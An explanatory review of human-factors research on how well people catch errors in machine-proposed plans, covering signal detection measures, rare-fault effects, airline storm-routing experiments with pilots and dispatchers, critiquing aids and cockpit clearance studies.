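# How well people catch errors in plans proposed by machines

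## What plan review asks of a person and how error detection is measured

In plan review, a person examines a machine-proposed plan before accepting, changing or rejecting it. Airlines, control rooms, hospitals and software teams all use some version of it and rely on the reviewer to notice when the plan is wrong. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, test whether reviewers notice. They usually give people faulty plans and count how many go undetected.

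Under management by consent, a machine may act only after a person approves its plan. For example, an operator might supervise three drones searching for a missing hiker. Planning software draws a route for each drone on a map, lists arrival times and expected battery use, and offers two buttons, approve and reject. The operator has ten seconds, which is enough time to read the arrival times, trace one route against the terrain, or check the battery figures, but probably not to do all of this for all three drones.

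### What can be wrong with a plan

An embedded error is a fault in a proposed plan that the reviewer could find from the information available. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are there for the overseer to see and whether the overseer can pick them out. If a drone display has no wind reading, an operator who approves a route into a gale has not missed an embedded error. The problem is the inadequate display, which needs a different fix from a reviewer's failure to notice an error.

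Faults also differ in what a reviewer has to do to find them. If the software built the route from a list of closed airspace that is two hours old, everything on the screen is consistent, and the only clue to the stale data is a timestamp. An omitted constraint, such as a missing rule about keeping enough battery for the flight home, is hard to spot because nothing on the screen shows it, so the operator has to remember the rule. An example of a misread goal is a route that covers the most ground per minute when the operator wanted the drones to search the hiker's last known position first. The route may be very good for covering ground, and only the operator knows that this was the wrong goal.

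A reviewer who has time to do the arithmetic can catch an infeasible step, such as a climb steeper than the drone can manage. The hardest error to catch is probably a workable plan that is worse than an available alternative. For example, all three drones might arrive safely, but six minutes later than if two of them had swapped sectors. To notice this, the reviewer has to think of the other plan and compare the two. The poor storm route that researchers offered to airline pilots and dispatchers was this kind of error.

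In November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, failed during the climb out of Singapore and threw debris through the aircraft. The monitoring system then produced alert after alert, each with actions for the crew to complete. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) recount in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* that the system often told the pilots to repeat the same actions while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. Each action may well have been sensible on its own, but the system's logic could not take the wider situation into account. The crew eventually set the list aside, worked out what still functioned, and landed.

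### Anchoring, automation bias and complacency

Three terms recur in explanations of why reviewers approve bad plans, and people often use them interchangeably. They describe different things.

Anchoring is a pull on judgement towards the first answer seen, here the machine's proposal. An anchored operator may work hard, studying the map and considering other routes, and still end up with a slight variation on the proposed one. Because the effect depends on seeing the proposal first, an obvious remedy is to have people decide before they see it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports face-matching experiments in which performance dropped steeply whenever the AI prediction was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance.

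Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. For example, an operator sees the words "route valid" and presses approve without looking at the map. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. This definition also covers an operator who looks at the map, sees the ridge in the drone's path, and disregards it.

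Complacency is putting less effort into checking an automated system than its reliability warrants, often over a long run of cases. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, an operator who has reviewed thirty good routes and also has to answer the radio may barely glance at the next route.

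The phrase "than its reliability warrants" matters because a glance may be enough checking if a planner almost never fails and its failures do little harm. People also don't always trust automation too much. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on diagnostic automation finds that people depend on a system more as its reliability rises, but by less than the improvement justifies. So before calling a reviewer complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how much checking was appropriate.

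Management by consent is a rule about who may act, not a kind of lapse. Any or none of these lapses can happen under it.

Wrong approvals look much alike from the outside, so to tell their causes apart, researchers have to record what the reviewer opened, looked at and compared, and in what order. Asking people how carefully they checked is a poor substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a silent defect, one that the automatic checks did not flag. Participants were often highly confident when they missed it. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw the evidence but misread it.

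### Four outcomes and two numbers

A plan is either sound or faulty, and the reviewer either lets it through or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer refuses or changes the plan | Reviewer approves the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is faulty or inferior | Correct rejection (hit) | Incorrect acceptance (missed error) |
| Plan is sound | Incorrect rejection (false alarm) | Correct acceptance |

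The terms "hit" and "false alarm" come from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. In plan review the signal is the fault, so rejecting a faulty plan is a hit. This causes some confusion because textbooks use "correct rejection" for rightly reporting that no signal is present, which in plan review means approving a sound plan. Some studies of AI advice also reverse the scheme and count accepting good advice as a hit.

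Let H be the share of faulty plans that a reviewer rejects, and F the share of sound plans they reject. Neither rate alone shows how well the reviewer can tell faulty plans from sound ones. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a memory test with 25 faces, all of which the participant has seen before. Someone who answers "yes" to every face scores 100% but may remember none of them. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects every plan has an H of 100%, even if they can't recognize a fault.

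The theory assumes that each plan gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. The impression varies from plan to plan and moment to moment, but it is stronger on average for faulty plans. Picture two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for sound plans and one for faulty ones. The reviewer rejects a plan when the impression passes some threshold. Two numbers then describe performance:

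d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty plans from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A reviewer is reluctant to reject plans if c is positive and rejects them readily if it is negative.

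Say a reviewer rejects 60% of faulty plans and 10% of sound ones. Then z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d' is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51. This reviewer is moderately good at spotting faults and leans towards approval.

Two people can be equally good at telling cases apart and still differ in their percentage of correct decisions. Wixted gives an example from a memory test. One person is right on 84% of old faces and 84% of new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also wrongly "recognises" half of the new ones, for an average of 74% correct. Their d' is the same, 2.0, and they differ only in their threshold for calling a face old. Similarly, training that raises the number of faults caught in plan review may have taught people nothing about faults, because they may just be rejecting more plans, both sound and faulty.

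The method has a practical weakness in experiments with few faulty plans. If a reviewer catches every fault, H is 1 and z(H) is undefined. A standard correction replaces a rate of 1 with (N − 0.5)/N, where N is the number of faulty plans, and a rate of 0 with 0.5/N. With three faulty plans per person, catching all three then counts as a hit rate of 0.83 and catching two as 0.67, so one plan changes d' by about half a unit. Wixted thinks that when many participants have rates of 0 or 1, researchers should fix the experiment before trying a different measure.

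### When faults are rare

The planner's error rate, the share of its proposed plans that are faulty, affects how likely the same reviewer's approvals and rejections are to be correct. The table keeps H at 60% and F at 10%, and compares a planner that is wrong 2% of the time with one that is wrong on 3 plans in 8, as in some experiments with teams of uncrewed vehicles.

| Out of 1,000 plans | 2% faulty | 3 in 8 faulty |
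|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans | 20 | 375 |
| Faulty plans caught | 12 | 225 |
| Faulty plans approved | 8 | 150 |
| Sound plans refused | 98 | about 62 |
| Share of refusals that were right | 11% | 78% |
| Share of approved plans that are faulty | 0.9% | 21% |

With the better planner, about nine in ten refusals are mistakes. This reviewer makes the right decision on 89% of plans, while someone who approved every plan without looking would be right on 98%. The reviewer, or their manager, might start to regard refusals as a nuisance.

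The table also assumes that H and F stay the same when faults become rare, and there is good reason to doubt that. The evidence comes mostly from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a baggage scan. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes work in which Wolfe and colleagues lowered the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

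Caruso, Fox and colleagues (*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before reporting a target, moved by 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". Their sensitivity, meaning how well they could tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ detectably from novices.

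A milder shift for the drone operator would raise c from 0.51 to 1.0 and leave d' at 1.53. The operator would then catch 41% of faulty plans and refuse about 4% of sound ones. In 1,000 plans, 20 of them faulty, about 12 faulty plans would get through instead of 8, and needless refusals would fall from 98 to 38.

This need not be carelessness. If p is the share of faulty plans and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold that minimises total mistakes is c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'. When 2% of plans are faulty, c is about 2.5, and a reviewer using that threshold would catch fewer than one of the 20 faults. Reviewing such a reliable planner only makes sense if a missed fault is much worse than a needless refusal. The original c of 0.51 is the best choice for someone who thinks a missed fault is about 22 times as bad.

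It is uncertain how far the search results apply to plan review. In the pooled studies, the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Plan reviewers often don't get this feedback, since a drone sent out with too little reserve usually returns anyway. Caruso and colleagues also note that in some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen their idea of what belongs in a category as it becomes rarer. A reviewer might do the same when judging something as vague as "worse than an alternative". Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which can result from publication bias, so 1.80 may be too high.

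There is a hint of something similar in interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 regular users of generative AI before the coding study. One described checking the system's work at first, then no longer bothering once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another recalled being jolted by a citation to an article that did not exist, which was a reminder to verify things. These are recollections from a handful of people, and the interviews did not establish how long such renewed care lasts. Still, they fit the idea that people look for faults when they have a recent reason to expect them. An experiment in which three plans in eight are bad constantly gives people that reason, so its miss rates could well be lower than those of a workplace where the planner seldom fails.

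### Why a study needs people who never saw the proposal

Measuring how a machine's proposal affects people's errors requires a comparison group that plans without the proposal. Suppose 40% of operators approve a bad route proposed by software. The forecast may have been misleading, and 40% of operators might have drawn the same route on an empty map. The effect of the proposal is the difference between the rates at which the two groups choose the bad route.

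People and machines tend to get the same cases wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared advised and unaided judgements across ten datasets, ranging from skin-lesion diagnosis to deepfake detection. When the AI was wrong and one unaided person had disagreed with it, a second unaided person gave the same wrong answer as the AI 53% of the time. Anchoring and automation bias cannot explain this, because neither person had seen the AI's answer.

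In the same data, people who saw the AI's advice were about 5 percentage points less accurate than people who did not when the AI was wrong, and about 5 points more accurate when it was right. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy, but by much less than a count of wrong answers alone would suggest.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a well-known study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. They made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers combines the help from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones in unknown proportions.

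Comparison with an unaided group can also reveal effects that don't show up in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received an AI recommendation, and some explored the evidence with AI tools that made no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who worked alone. Those who explored without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as the unaided group. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did nothing to stop recommendations from lowering the threshold.

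When this design is applied to plans, the unaided group needs the same data and the same time as the reviewers. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the proposal with the effect of a richer display or a longer look. The unaided group also has no H or F, because someone who never saw a plan cannot reject it. Researchers can instead compare the plans that each group ends up with.

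## Airline pilots and dispatchers offered a poor route around storms

In the early 1990s, researchers at Ohio State University and their collaborators tested how airline pilots and dispatchers review routes proposed by a computer. One group planned without seeing a proposed route, which makes it possible to estimate how much the proposal changed people's choices.

The task was to change a flight's route after take-off. An airliner leaves with a plan that sets its route, altitudes and speeds, but crews rarely follow it exactly, because storms move, traffic builds up and airports close. Pilots share the replanning with air traffic controllers and with dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground. For *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) recruited 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged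 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot spent about an hour and a half learning a program called the Flight Planning Testbed, then worked through the same four storm cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

### Three versions of one program

The program ran on two screens. One showed a map with the aircraft, its possible routes and either the current weather or the forecast for an hour later. The other listed each leg of a route with its altitude and a one-word summary of the worst turbulence. A panel at the bottom compared up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance. All 30 pilots had these displays, but not all of them could come up with a new route in the same way.

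Ten pilots had to sketch a route around the storms by clicking from one navigation point to the next. The computer filled in the altitudes, times and fuel.

Ten others could sketch a route or request one by setting a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept. The computer then found the shortest route within those limits.

For the last ten pilots, the computer proposed a route as soon as the case opened, using the strictest limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. These pilots could still sketch a route or request another. The experimenter told them which limits the computer had used and that they could accept its route, keep the original one or develop their own.

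The sketching group had some help, since the computer did its fuel calculations. But the group had the same weather data as the others and never saw a proposed route, so it can serve as the comparison group.

### A route between two storm cells

In Case 3, the pilot was two minutes into a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area ahead, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. The aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000 feet, and one of the tallest storms was directly on its route. The pilot could go around to the west or east, but both ways had problems.

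The computer automatically suggested going east, between two large, severe storm cells and very close to where the forecast placed an intense one. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and the two cells could have grown together around the aircraft. The program could not account for this because its search treated the forecast as certain. The researchers chose this weather from real records because they knew it would make the program suggest a poor route.

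This was an embedded error, since the pilots had what they needed to find it. The map showed both storm cells, one on either side of the proposed route. The screen didn't show how reliable the forecast was, but airline pilots know that storms don't always follow forecasts. The experimenter's introduction may have made this harder to remember. It described the route as "based on constraints of no turbulence and no precipitation", which sounds safe, without mentioning that the route would avoid both only if the forecast was right.

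The table gives the main results for all four cases, with ten pilots in each group.

| | Sketched | Could request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: did not take the faster northern way | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

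### What ten pilots per group can show

Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote a longer report on the same 30 pilots, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. They write that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The difference was three people, or four pilots in ten rather than one in ten.

Layton and colleagues gave significance tests for several results, but not for this one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 30% that a gap at least as large as one in ten against four in ten would appear if the suggestion made no difference. A chi-square test across all three groups, the kind the researchers used for Cases 1 and 2, also gives about 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +60 percentage points, so the suggestion may have had no effect on which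 pilots went east, or it may have swayed more than half of them.

The experiment was too small to settle this. One pilot in the sketching group went east, so at least seven of the ten pilots in the automatic group would have had to go east for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true rates were 10% and 40%, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about 15% of the time. The researchers would have needed more than 30 pilots per group to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

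There is even less evidence that an automatic suggestion does more harm than a requested one, since the results for those groups differ by one pilot. An interim report, *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), also gave different numbers. After 27 pilots had taken part, 4 of 10 had gone east in the automatic group, 1 of 7 in the sketching group and 0 of 9 in the request group. The final figure for the request group was 3 of 10, and adding one pilot cannot account for that increase. The interim count may have included only pilots who later agreed that the eastern route was a very poor choice, because Smith and McCoy describe the count that way.

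Before Case 3, every pilot in the automatic group had seen the computer suggest two sensible routes, which may have made them more willing to accept the third. Because nobody saw Case 3 first, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from those earlier successes. Each pilot also saw only one faulty suggestion, which is too few to calculate how well any individual could tell faulty routes from sound ones.

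Layton and colleagues end their paper with a stronger claim, that a system design could "induce 40% of the pilots studied" to select a poor plan. The 40% is four of the ten pilots in the automatic group. Of all 30 pilots, eight (27%) took the eastern route. "Induce" also implies that the suggestion caused all four choices, but one of the ten sketching pilots arrived at the same route on his own. At that rate, about one of the four would probably have gone east anyway, so the best estimate of the suggestion's effect is 30 percentage points, with the wide margin of error given above.

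With only ten pilots in each group, the counts are less informative than the researchers' records of what each pilot opened, drew and said. Those records can show how people go about the task.

### Why pilots who considered alternatives still went east

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, significantly more than in the other groups. This comparison probably favors the automatic group somewhat, because the computer had already supplied a route in one direction and the pilots needed to add only one more. Still, since only one pilot in the group did not add one, at least three of the four who accepted the eastern route had worked out an alternative first and did not accept the computer's route blindly.

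One of the four began by comparing the suggested route with the original, before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route through Amarillo and Roswell. When he checked it for turbulence, the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected it and took the eastern route. Several pilots in the group followed much the same steps.

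A pilot in the request group handled the same problem differently. He asked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation, so the computer gave him the eastern route too. He examined the weather, sketched a western route and also found moderate turbulence near the end. But he raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it, and after comparing the routes further, he chose the western one.

The pilots who gave up on the western route were using a shortcut called elimination by aspects, which means discarding an option as soon as it fails on one criterion. Comparing routes by forecast turbulence favoured the computer's eastern route, because the program had built it to have none. That route's weakness was that the storms might not follow the forecast, which a check based on the same forecast couldn't reveal. Once the pilots had eliminated the western route, they saw no other plausible option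 and fell back on the computer's suggestion.

This is a form of anchoring in which people do search for alternatives, but only narrowly. The pilots looked for a reason to reject the western route and found one. They don't seem to have looked as hard for a reason to reject the eastern route, which remained the default. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation because it doesn't identify which step in the pilots' thinking went wrong.

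The pilots knew enough to recognise the fault. In a debriefing after the four cases, the experimenters asked each pilot to evaluate the full range of possible routes, including ones he had not explored. According to Smith and McCoy, all four pilots in the automatic group who had gone east concluded that this was a very poor choice. The questions may have made the pilots suspect that something was wrong, so their answers may overstate what they would have noticed unprompted. But the answers suggest that the pilots would have benefited from comparing the routes side by side, on more than one criterion, before choosing.

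### How drawing a route directs attention

Case 1 gives the clearest evidence of why sketching might help. The flight was from the Portland area to Northbrook, near Chicago, and a solid line of thunderstorms lay across its route. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. In each of the two groups with computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two sketching pilots chose that route, and six chose one farther north. Unlike the result in Case 3, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.004).

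The routes split at a navigation point in South Dakota. From there, a pilot could take the more direct route south-east towards Sioux Falls, or keep north of the storms by heading for Redwood Falls in Minnesota. Pilots sketching a route had to zoom in to click on one or the other, and could then see that the leg to Sioux Falls passed close to the forecast storms. This seems to have made them think about what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One wondered aloud what he would do "if the system moved further north and the thunderstorms started to pop up".

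Pilots with a computer-generated route never had to make this choice. Eighteen of the 20 looked at the whole route on the national map and concluded that it was fine. One of them set his limits, saw that the resulting route was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, and selected it. He said nothing to suggest that he considered how the storm might move, though people who think aloud don't say everything they think.

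The researchers had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they expected this to matter in Case 3. They did not foresee that the sketching pilots would choose a more cautious route in Case 1, because the researchers, too, had not thought through what the uncertainty meant for that storm.

None of the northern routes in Case 1 was a mistake, so the case shows a difference in what pilots thought about, not that sketching prevented an error. Drawing a route leg by leg can also cause errors. The one sketching pilot who took the poor eastern route in Case 3 did so through a series of small decisions. From Pueblo, he chose Amarillo over Tucumcari because Amarillo was farther from a storm. From Amarillo, he chose Wichita Falls over Abilene and Tucumcari. This committed him to passing between the two severe cells, and he never went back to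 compare the eastern and western routes.

He was also looking at the wrong map. The forecast showed storms just south of Pueblo, but the current weather map, which was the relevant one so early in the flight, showed none. In the debriefing he said that the western route was clearly better. Zooming in on one leg at a time had helped pilots notice a local danger in Case 1, but it made the important choice in Case 3, which side of a large storm system to take, easier to miss.

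### When the computer's route was better

Suggestions also prevented mistakes. Case 2 was a flight from Oakland to Joliet with a line of storms ahead. The line looked smaller to the south, which made that direction tempting, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer than the northern one. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north, as did nine of the ten in the request group.

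Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind map, so they did not know about the headwinds. Pilots in the request group made better choices, even though only three of the ten looked at the winds, compared with seven of the sketching pilots. The request group chose well because the computer had found a good route. A manager who saw only their choices might think they had reviewed the route well, and would have no warning of what could happen when the computer's route was poor.

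Sketching was slow and sometimes wasted fuel. In Case 3, two pilots each made six attempts at a route before settling on one. Another went all the way around the eastern side of the storm system and used 24% more fuel than he would have on the more reasonable western route. He still counts as one of the nine sketching pilots who avoided the computer's poor route. Counting only the pilots who took that route misses other poor plans, which are most likely in the group that had to invent its own. This makes sketching look somewhat better than it was, although wasting fuel is less serious than flying between two severe storms.

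Sometimes there was no clear right answer. In Case 4, an isolated storm near Dallas was moving slowly north-east, towards the shorter, northern route around it. The southern route took 3 minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel, but followed pilots' common rule of passing upwind of a thunderstorm. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south, and three stayed on the original route at a higher altitude. The researchers considered all three choices acceptable. A pilot might therefore have rejected the computer's northern route because they put more weight on avoiding the storm, not because they had caught an error.

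### The same cases with dispatchers

The researchers also ran the experiment with dispatchers, as Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) report in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. They tested both groups over the same period, and 27 of a planned 30 dispatchers took part. Dispatchers are a useful second group because their job is to plan routes from a desk, using much the same kind of information that the program displayed.

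In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) analysed the 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots together. A brittle program works well in the situations its designers planned for but fails in others, as the flight planner did when the forecast was unreliable. Smith and colleagues concluded that a recommendation can change how people assess a situation and evaluate the alternatives if they see it early in their own thinking, and that a poor one can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

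This extends the finding to a second profession and nearly doubles the sample, but 57 people are still few for comparing three versions of a program. If the dispatchers had divided evenly between the versions and gone east in Case 3 at the same rates as the pilots, about 2 of 19 people in the sketching group and 8 of 19 in the automatic group would have gone east. Fisher's test would then give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the 5% level, so even the pooled sample is too small to reliably detect an effect of the size seen among the pilots. The dispatchers also worked on the same four storms and the same faulty route, so including them doesn't make the evidence more varied.

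### Planning first

If seeing a suggestion early narrows people's search, one remedy is to have them make their own plan first. The experiment did not test this, because no group planned first and then saw the computer's route. The sketching group may be the best support for the remedy, since only one of its ten pilots took the poor route in Case 3, but those pilots never saw a suggestion.

The cases suggest where planning a route first might help. A pilot who had sketched the southern route in Case 2 could have compared it with the computer's northern one and seen that he would save 8 minutes. In Case 3, a pilot who had already settled on a western route would have had reasons for it, and might have judged the eastern suggestion more critically. Planning first might not have helped the pilot who went east on his own, because he might have taken the computer's matching route as confirmation.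 As Berger and colleagues found with AI advice, people and machines often make the same mistakes independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Planning first also takes time that a crew may not have. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could instead show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. This might have helped the pilots who accepted the eastern route by default, because they would have had to compare it with a good western one. The program could also warn pilots when a route passed close to a developing storm, or withhold such a route. The researchers did not test these ideas, and they cautioned that people might fixate on the computer's options and miss a better one.

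*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested two kinds of decision support with 32 professional pilots in a realistic setting. Recommendations tend to make people reason backwards, from a proposed answer to the evidence for it. Continuous support helped pilots reason forwards, from the information to a decision, and they thought more about matters beyond the system's limits, as the storm case required. They decided faster when they had both kinds of support, though their forward reasoning could be disrupted. In their comments, pilots favoured tools that help them gather information quickly over tools that recommend an answer.

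### Having the computer criticise the person's plan

Another remedy is to have the person make the plan and the computer review it. A critiquing program takes the problem and the person's partial or finished answer, and returns comments on that answer. It can be useful even when it lacks the information to solve the whole problem, since it can still point out a missed step.

Some of the same researchers tested this in hospital blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may need to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack donated red cells. The technologist tests the blood against several samples of cells with known markers and works out from the pattern of reactions which antibodies are present. Technologists can easily settle on one antibody that explains the results and overlook a second.

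Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, gave four cases to two groups of technologists, one using a critiquing program called AIDA and the other working without decision support. The group with AIDA had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate (p < 0.000005). This is much stronger statistical evidence than the flight-planning study provides for Case 3, although a p-value doesn't show how many misdiagnoses the program prevented.

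The study compared critiquing with no help at all. Technologists did better with AIDA than without it, but no group received the program's own diagnosis at the start. The study therefore doesn't show whether a critique works better than a recommendation, which is the question the storm case raises. Other researchers have tried a cockpit aid that only checked pilots' own plans.

A critique can also be wrong, for the same reasons as a suggestion. Suppose the flight planner in Case 3 had reviewed pilots' routes instead of proposing its own, and had still treated the forecast as certain. It would have warned a pilot about turbulence on a western route, but he might well have kept that route, since he would have had his own reasons for choosing it and could have flown higher to avoid the turbulence. A pilot who had sketched the eastern route, between the two storm cells, would have received no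 warning.

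## Consenting to clearances and vehicle schedules under time pressure

Pilots in the storm cases could sketch several routes before choosing one. During a descent, a crew has much less time, and may have to accept or refuse an instruction while slowing the aircraft and preparing to land. In two sets of experiments, people decided whether to approve plans under this kind of pressure. In one, Boeing 757 pilots received air traffic clearances that led to a conflict. In the other, researchers at MIT varied how often software prompted an operator to consider a new schedule for a team of uncrewed vehicles.

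### Two kinds of conflict

A clearance is an instruction from air traffic control, such as to descend to a given altitude. Pilots of modern airliners usually enter the new altitude or route into the autopilot panel or the flight management computer, which stores the planned route, altitudes and speeds, and the autopilot flies it. Data link sends clearances to the cockpit as digital messages, and software can load them for the pilot, who then only has to read the message and consent.

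*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots could make informed decisions about what they were consenting to. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to a series of clearances. Each scenario contained a different conflict, which the pilots had to notice to stop the automation from doing something wrong.

In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is the problem. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides goal conflicts into impossible and inappropriate goals. An impossible goal contradicts the aircraft's current state, such as a clearance to "descend" to 12,000 feet when the aircraft is at 11,000. An inappropriate goal, such as a clearance to fly faster than the legal limit for that altitude, breaks a regulation or another constraint on the flight.

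In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want. It may do more or less than the pilot expects, or do the task differently.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) gives an example from the Boeing 757. When air traffic control moves a flight to a different runway and the pilot enters the change, the flight computer deletes all the altitude restrictions on the descent. The designers chose this because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new descent profile. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to meet the original restrictions. A pilot who doesn't notice the deletion will probably miss an assigned altitude.

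Strictly speaking, only the implementation conflicts are faults in a machine's plan. In a goal conflict, the clearance is wrong and the automation carries it out. The pilot's decision is much the same in both cases, though, because the automation will act on the clearance unless the pilot steps in.

### Why pilots missed what the automation added

The pilots often missed the conflicts, so they let the automation go ahead. They did worse under time pressure. They were particularly poor at finding implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

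This makes sense given how pilots monitor a highly automated cockpit. Olson describes a shift from scanning all the instruments in turn to checking particular ones to confirm that the system is doing what the pilot expects. These checks work well when the automation does too little. A pilot who has entered a new runway and doesn't see it on the display knows that something is wrong. But if the runway is there, a pilot who doesn't already know that the system has deleted altitude restrictions has no reason to check for them.

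Catching goal conflicts requires less knowledge of the software. Pilots who know the aircraft is at 11,000 feet can see that it can't descend to 12,000, even if they know nothing about how the flight computer works.

The deleted restrictions were still an embedded error, because a pilot could call up the relevant page of the flight computer and see that they were gone. But the computer's small screen shows only a fraction of its data at once, so the pilot had to realise that the page was worth checking and remember where to find it. Even then, the page could be hard to read. One page was cluttered with numbers that looked alike, and according to Olson, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened it missed the error even though it showed the information they needed to detect it.

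More than three-quarters of the pilots who opened that page found the error, so getting pilots to the right page might prevent many misses. But these pilots may have been more careful than the others, or may already have suspected a problem, so a pilot sent there by a checklist might do less well.

Pilots were also less likely to notice a clearance to descend to an altitude above their own if software had loaded it into the flight computer and autopilot. Olson found that these pilots knew less about the current state of the aircraft. When the aircraft unexpectedly began to climb, some were slow to step in, and some tried to troubleshoot an autopilot that was working correctly. Entering an altitude by hand may prompt a pilot to compare it with the current one. Sketching a route leg by leg seems to have had a similar benefit in the first storm case.

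Olson and Sarter also compared graphic and text displays of the clearances. They attribute the missed conflicts partly to poor feedback from the automation and partly to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. A clearer display of the clearance might help pilots notice a goal conflict, but it would do little to reveal an implementation conflict unless it also showed what the flight computer was about to change.

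The experiment used eight scenarios, which limits what it can show about each kind of conflict. Olson and Sarter distinguish two kinds of goal conflict and three of implementation conflict, so if the scenarios covered all five, each kind had fewer than two examples on average. The finding about automation that does more than expected may therefore depend on one or two features of the Boeing 757, though the explanation for it is plausible well beyond that aircraft.

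### Trust, experience and a preference for consent

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation on the same research, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who assumes that controllers are right has less reason to question a clearance. The effect of low trust in the automation is more surprising, since distrustful pilots would seem more likely to catch errors. Perhaps they use the automation less and so know less about what it will do.

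Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were less likely than those with fewer or more hours to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automated data link system. Olson suggests they had forgotten some of their initial training but hadn't yet gained enough experience to make up for it. The study divided only 30 pilots into experience groups, so this could easily be a chance result.

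In a survey that Olson and Sarter published in 1998, pilots nevertheless preferred management by consent, in which the automation asks for their approval before acting. The preference is reasonable, because it gives pilots a chance to stop a bad action. But the experiment shows that this chance is not enough, because a pilot with full authority to refuse a clearance can still approve a change without knowing about it.

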